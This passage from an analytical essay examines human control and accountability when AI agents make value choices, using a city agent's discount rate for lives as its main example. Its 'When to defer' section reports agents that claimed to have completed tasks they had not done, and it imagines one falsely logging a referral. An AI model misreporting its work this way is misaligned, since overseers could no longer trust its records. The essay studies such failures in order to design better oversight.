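B now beats A's 10 lives, and the agent no longer needs to ask. But B would lose if she gave the lower rate less than about a 41% chance, and nobody can check whether 60% is right. Averaging across moral views is also contestable, since someone who thinks all discounting is wrong may not accept that their view should be diluted by 40%. The formula moves the value choice from the rate to the probabilities, where the council is less likely to see it. A range with a referral keeps the disagreement visible but gives the official more work.

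### Control on paper

An agenda, a schedule of inspections and a record of revisions look like control even if nobody reads them. Baum and colleagues consider this illusion of control the most immediate objection to their approach, and warn of "oversight theatre" that satisfies regulators without changing what the agent does. They reply that an agenda that includes reasons is harder to mistake for a compliance form, that an inspection for patterns is visibly different from mere record-keeping, and that the principal remains answerable whether or not she went through the procedure. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion, and claim only that it makes it identifiable.

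Identifying it takes a deliberate test. The city could narrow the range in the agenda from 0–5% to 0–3% and run schemes A and B again. B wins at every rate in the new range, so an agent that follows the agenda should stop referring the case and rank B first. If its output doesn't change, the agent is not following the agenda. To test the inspection, a colleague could secretly add a ranking that breaks the agenda to the official's monthly pile and see whether she finds it. Both tests take little effort, but an organisation that only wants the paperwork has little reason to run them.

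A sceptic could go further and judge control by its results alone. CNA (2018), an American research centre that analyses naval and military operations, recommended that the weapons talks focus on outcomes instead of processes such as human control. Armies can at least count the civilians they harm, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a choice of discount rate succeeded. Control over value choices therefore has to be judged more by the quality of the process, and an empty process does more damage.

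### When to defer

Current agents may be unable to meet the demands. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues that catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In some cases, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. Such an agent could record that it had referred a ranking to the official without doing so, and she would find nothing wrong in its log, so the city would need a record from separate software.

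Baum and colleagues argue that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on these demands and current technology can't meet them, organisations should defer deployment rather than relax the demands. They think the evidence suggests that today's systems do fall short. An advantage of this position is that a supplier can't lower the standard by pointing to what its product can do. But while the city waits, an official does the work by hand, and she may enter 3.5% out of habit, the same figure the agent would enter. Baum and colleagues also don't specify how reliably an agent must follow its agenda to pass, so two cities could apply the same demands and reach opposite decisions.

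The answer probably depends on the task. The road-safety agent uses an explicit formula, drafts rankings that the city can redo, and takes its range of rates from a file that the official can edit. If tests show that it follows the file, there is little reason to wait. An agent that ranks housing applications by overall impression is a much worse candidate, because nobody can reliably compare an impression with an agenda, and a wrongly refused family may lose a home. The research leader can let her agent sort the mail and decline conference invitations, while she answers the students herself until she has seen it handle their requests properly in a trial.

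## Accountability: who answers for the choice

Even if a city tests its agent, writes an agenda and inspects the results, some residents will object to a ranking. Suppose the council builds scheme A, and a woman who lives near the site of scheme B asks who decided that 14 lives there count for less than 10 elsewhere. The official may truthfully reply that the agent ranked the schemes. The supplier that set up the agent may truthfully reply that it never chose a discount rate, and the developer of the underlying model may truthfully say it has never heard of either scheme.

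### How a responsibility gap could arise

Matthias makes the classic argument that nobody is responsible in such cases in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument starts with ordinary machines. A woman who burns her house down with a candle is responsible, because she knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. In general, an operator learns from the manual what a machine will do, and with that knowledge she takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer.

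No manual can do this for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
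2. Some actions of learning machines follow from rules that nobody wrote and nobody can read, so nobody had that control or knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for those actions.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the argument to war. In its example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own and not because of a targeting error. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less responsible they are, much as parents are less responsible for children who have left home. The commander took a risk, as she does when she orders artillery fire, but if the aircraft really chose its target, her orders did not determine the choice. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent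 enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to answer for what they do. An army that uses them must either hold nobody responsible, which is unfair to the dead, or unfairly blame the commander.

The second premise is weaker for the road-safety agent than for the lift. Engineers can't find the discount rate by reading the model's numbers, but anyone could have found it in the spreadsheet after a ten-minute trial appraisal, so not knowing it is hard to excuse. The premise is more plausible for an agent that ranks housing applications by overall impression, since a test may not reveal what influenced its rankings.

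Several replies deny that there is a responsibility gap, even in war. Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) ends by claiming that there are "no killer robots, just us". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also rejects the gap, while *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) traces the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any machine. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that lawyers have long dealt with similar cases, because people have always used other people to do their dirty work.

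Accountability depends largely on whether responsibility for taking a risk includes responsibility for the results. A commander who launches a weapon she knows is unpredictable controls the launch, even if she doesn't control each target, and few people would accept the weapon's unpredictability as an excuse. But if the official never realised that the ranking involved a value choice, she can't have knowingly accepted that risk. To hold her responsible, the city would have to show that she should have noticed.

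### Blaming the nearest person

In practice somebody usually gets the blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for something she barely controlled, which protects the technology.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instruments the operators relied on suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed human error, and even the presidential commission, which criticised the plant's design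 and management, wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

The official who signs the ranking is in a similar position. Her name is on the document and residents bring their complaints to the building where she works, but her screen showed her two figures and no discount rate. If the city disciplines her, the supplier has no reason to change the screen. Sparrow raised a related doubt about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but bases that decision on one the computer has already made.

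### The chain of command

Diplomats have mostly settled the matter by declaring that people remain accountable. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS holds that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that states should consider this throughout a weapon's life. Measure A puts each weapon under a responsible chain of command. A later part requires that chain to be human. It also requires states to suppress violations of the law and to maintain effective procedures for investigating and reporting incidents and acting on the findings.

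This rules out the excuse that the machine did it, but it does not refute Matthias, because a government can assign responsibility to an officer who had no real control. A chain of command does give investigators a route to follow. If a munition hits a harbour radar, they can ask whether the operator ignored a warning, whether the commander set too wide a search area, and whether the staff gave her an old map. An inquiry that goes up the chain is less likely to stop at the operator. However, the procedures in the draft are internal, so armies would largely investigate themselves.

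Writers disagree about whether accountability is part of control. Article 36 included it among its elements of meaningful human control in 2013. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, objects that control has to affect how the weapon behaves, whereas responsibility is assessed after the attack. She considers accountability vital but separate. Stop Killer Robots argues that accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control. This becomes circular if control is also defined to include accountability.

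A commander who expects to explain herself to an inquiry may choose a smaller search area, which changes what the weapon does. The prospect of having to answer is therefore a means of control, even though Trabucco is right that a court martial can't redirect a missile that has already landed. Answering for one decision can also change the next, and this matters more for a city that produces 200 rankings a year. If the council questions the rate behind a ranking in March, the official can change that rate before April. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition also makes accountability part of control, since it requires a person who can properly answer for the system.

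### Three parties to one discount rate

An office has no commander, but several people in turn shaped the result. Suppose the agent used a rate of 3.5%, and the council would have wanted 1.5% if anyone had asked.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, which trained the model | From tests, that the model tends to use 3.5% when nobody specifies a rate, but nothing about this city | The training, or whether the model reports the rate it used |
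| The deployer (here the supplier), which configured the agent | That the agent would compare present and future lives, and that its instructions gave no rate | The instructions, the layout of the report, and a check that stops rankings without a stated rate |
| The official, who accepted the ranking | That scheme B saves more lives, later, and that something must have pushed it into second place | Whether to ask, run the ranking again, refer it to the council or refuse to sign |

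How much responsibility the official bears depends on the supplier and the developer. If the report leaves out the unadjusted figures, she has much less information to judge by, and more of the responsibility belongs to the supplier, which designed the report. The developer knows least about the schemes but has the widest influence, because its default affects every city that uses the model. The council is also partly responsible if it never told anyone how to treat future residents.

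Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), rejects dividing responsibility into shares, such as half for the supplier and a quarter for each of the others. If two assassins each fire a bullet and it takes both to kill the victim, each is fully responsible for the death. The ranking is a similar case, since a different decision by any of the three would probably have changed the result or brought the question to the council. Each is therefore fully answerable for the ranking, though the size of a contribution may still determine whom residents should ask first.

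Kiener excludes anyone whose contribution never took effect. If the supplier's template had fixed the rate at 3.5%, the model's own tendency would have made no difference, and the developer could truthfully deny having caused the ranking. Kiener also leaves aside the difficulties about omissions, which are hard to avoid here because much of what the supplier and the official did wrong was a failure to act.

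### The missing standard of error

Identifying the people involved doesn't settle whether any of them made a mistake, but with weapons the law often does. Sparrow's example works because readers know that bombing soldiers who have surrendered is a crime. In harder cases, lawyers can disagree about whether the harm to civilians was proportionate, but they argue within a body of law that binds both sides. Incidents that "may involve violations" of humanitarian law also trigger the draft's investigations, so without a legal standard nobody would know when to open one.

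Some discount rates can be shown to be wrong. An official who uses 3.5% for lives under the Treasury's guidance has broken a rule. In a city without a rule, very few people would defend a rate of 20%, which would shrink scheme B to 2.3 lives. But the council in the earlier example accepted every rate between 0% and 5% as reasonable, and within that range there is no agreed test that the official could fail.

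Hindsight doesn't show whether the city chose the wrong discount rate, either. It can show that a strike was a mistake, as when investigators find that a supposed barracks was a school. But suppose the city builds A, and ten years later 14 people die at the site of B, as the forecast predicted. These deaths are terrible for the families, but they don't show that the rate was too high, because the city expected them when it chose. If it had built B, 10 other people would have died sooner.

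This makes liability for a bad outcome hard to apply, because a court has to know what counts as a loss before it can award damages. At a discount rate of 1.5%, B was worth 12.1 present lives, so choosing A lost the city the equivalent of 2.1 lives. At 5%, B was worth 8.6, so the same choice gained the equivalent of 1.4. The court would have to pick a rate to decide whether there was an overall loss, and so make the value choice itself.

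A duty to give reasons needs much less. The official has to say which rate the ranking used, who chose it, what the alternatives were and why this one seemed right. People who favour 0% and people who favour 5% can agree that she owes them this explanation, and can agree when she has failed to give it. The council could go further and declare any ranking without a stated rate invalid, which would give it a standard of error for the procedure, though not for the rate.

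However, an agent can produce a page of reasons in seconds, and a supplier that only has to explain itself may find explaining cheaper than improving its product. A well-documented choice can also be terrible. It makes sense to keep liability for faults that people can identify without settling the ethical questions, such as wrong arithmetic, a broken rule or a concealed rate, and to rely on reasons and elections for the rest.

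### Answering without fault

Should the official still have to answer if she did everything right? Suppose she tested the agent in May and it used 1.5%. The supplier then updated the model without telling her, and in June she signed a ranking that used 3.5%. The control and knowledge conditions suggest she is not responsible.

Kiener argues that she can still be answerable. The argument starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Most people would be appalled if he called it bad luck and drove on. He owes the parents an acknowledgement of his part in the death and an account of the care he took, even if that account is little more than "I did my best". Kiener calls this strict moral answerability and gives a sufficient condition for it. A person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused or contributed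 to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

The supporting argument adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach but can't do it today, that reason persists as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, a driver's reasons to protect pedestrians still apply after an accident, and answering to the family is part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions to the case, not as a conclusive proof.

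Strict answerability differs from strict liability in law, under which a person may have to pay or face punishment however careful she was. The driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care, but he still has to answer for what happened.

Baum and colleagues apply the idea to principals, the people who delegate to AI agents. If a principal's agenda was reasonable and harm occurs anyway, she must answer for it but is not to blame. If she wrote the agenda carelessly or never inspected the results, she may deserve blame. If she did her part and the software failed to follow the agenda, the provider must answer as well. They add that a student whom the agent has cut off from supervision has a right to demand an answer, even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent decided.

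In the city's case, it is unclear who would ask for an account of the choice, because the people who would die at scheme B's site in ten years cannot be identified today, and some may not be born yet. Residents near the site can speak for them to some extent, but the city may need an auditor whose job is to ask on behalf of future residents.

### Objections to strict answerability

The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people answer only for what reflects their judgement. The lorry driver has no bad reason to disown and no policy to revise, so he has nothing to answer for. On this view, people must also have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the driver had none because he could not foresee the accident. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that he had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions such as checking his brakes. The official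 likewise had an opportunity in May to ask the supplier for notice of updates. This reply is weaker for types of choice that nobody had yet thought of, because it is hard to take precautions against them.

Others may feel that a duty to explain is not enough to fill the gap, because what was missing was somebody to blame. Kiener answers that a lack of responsibility is a gap only if we need someone to be responsible. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, and nobody needs to be. If people reliably answered for harm, it is unclear why we would also need to blame someone when nobody was at fault. This argument is persuasive for the choice of a discount rate, but less so for the bombing of surrendering soldiers, because their relatives may reasonably want a conviction, and an apology from a blameless commander would not replace one.

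Luck also affects who has to answer. If two drivers are equally careful and one hits a child, only that driver has to answer. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach redistributes luck without abolishing it, since a principal is now lucky if her agenda happens to cover the cases that arise. They add that she is answerable however the cases turn out, and that luck affects only whether her answer amounts to a justification, an excuse or an admission of fault. But under Kiener's condition, harm triggers the duty to answer, so a careful official whose agent happens to cause none has nothing to answer for. The city can reduce this element of luck by requiring reasons for a random sample of rankings, including those nobody has complained about. This also suits value choices because the outcome rarely shows which of them were bad.

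Kiener himself worries that too many people will be answerable. Engineers, testers, designers, regulators and users may all have contributed to one accident. The victims can't question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. Kiener (2022) argues that suitably placed people can make themselves answerable for harm by AI just by declaring it, and he develops this account in a book on strict answerability (Kiener 2025). A mayor could announce before the agent starts work that she will answer for its rankings. If she instead presses a junior official to make the announcement, the city has made that official a moral crumple zone.

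### Published values and working records

Whoever is accountable for the choice needs some basis for explaining it. Some developers now publish the values they want their models to have. The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lets a city compare the company's intentions with what the agent did, and question the company about any difference. But it does not give a discount rate for lives. Such documents also describe what the developer intends, and the model may turn out differently. Claude's answers, for example, differ between languages in ways that were not planned.

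A list of measured defaults would be more useful to the official. For example, a developer could report that in 1,000 road appraisals without instructions, its model used a discount rate of 3.5% in 700, lower rates in 200 and no discounting in 100. She would then know that there was a choice to make, and roughly what would happen if she left it to the agent. Developers revise both their documents and their models, so the city should record which version of each was current when the agent produced a ranking.

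The people who used the agent must supply the other half of the answer. Moral philosophers who write with AI face a similar problem. In *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, first posted in November 2025, Loi (2026) proposes that they document how their work came about. One objection is that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who or what produced it, so readers should judge only the result. Loi replies that philosophers disagree about what ethical inquiry is and how to assess it, so judging only the result favours one side of that dispute. A record of the process lets each school assess the work by its own standards.

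The proposal has five elements: a declaration, navigation, a documentation account, process documentation and development records. Loi applied it to the paper itself. Models drafted passages, which Loi accepted or overruled, and an archive shows which draft went into which revision. The models also drafted the archived record, under Loi's direction, so a sceptical reader has to trust them for the record as well as for the paper.

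The official could keep a much shorter record. For schemes A and B, she might write that the agent proposed 3.5%, that she reran the ranking at 1.5% and got the opposite result, and that the council chose 1.5% on 4 June. A philosopher's record has to show that a view is her own, and the official's also has to show that somebody with the authority to decide adopted it.

Loi expects people to underreport their use of AI, especially in their most important work, because disclosure can harm their reputation. An official has the same incentive to underreport when the honest entry would be "the agent chose the rate and I did not notice". She is more likely to write it if the city accepts it as an answer, asks what she will change, and disciplines only officials who were careless or hid what happened.
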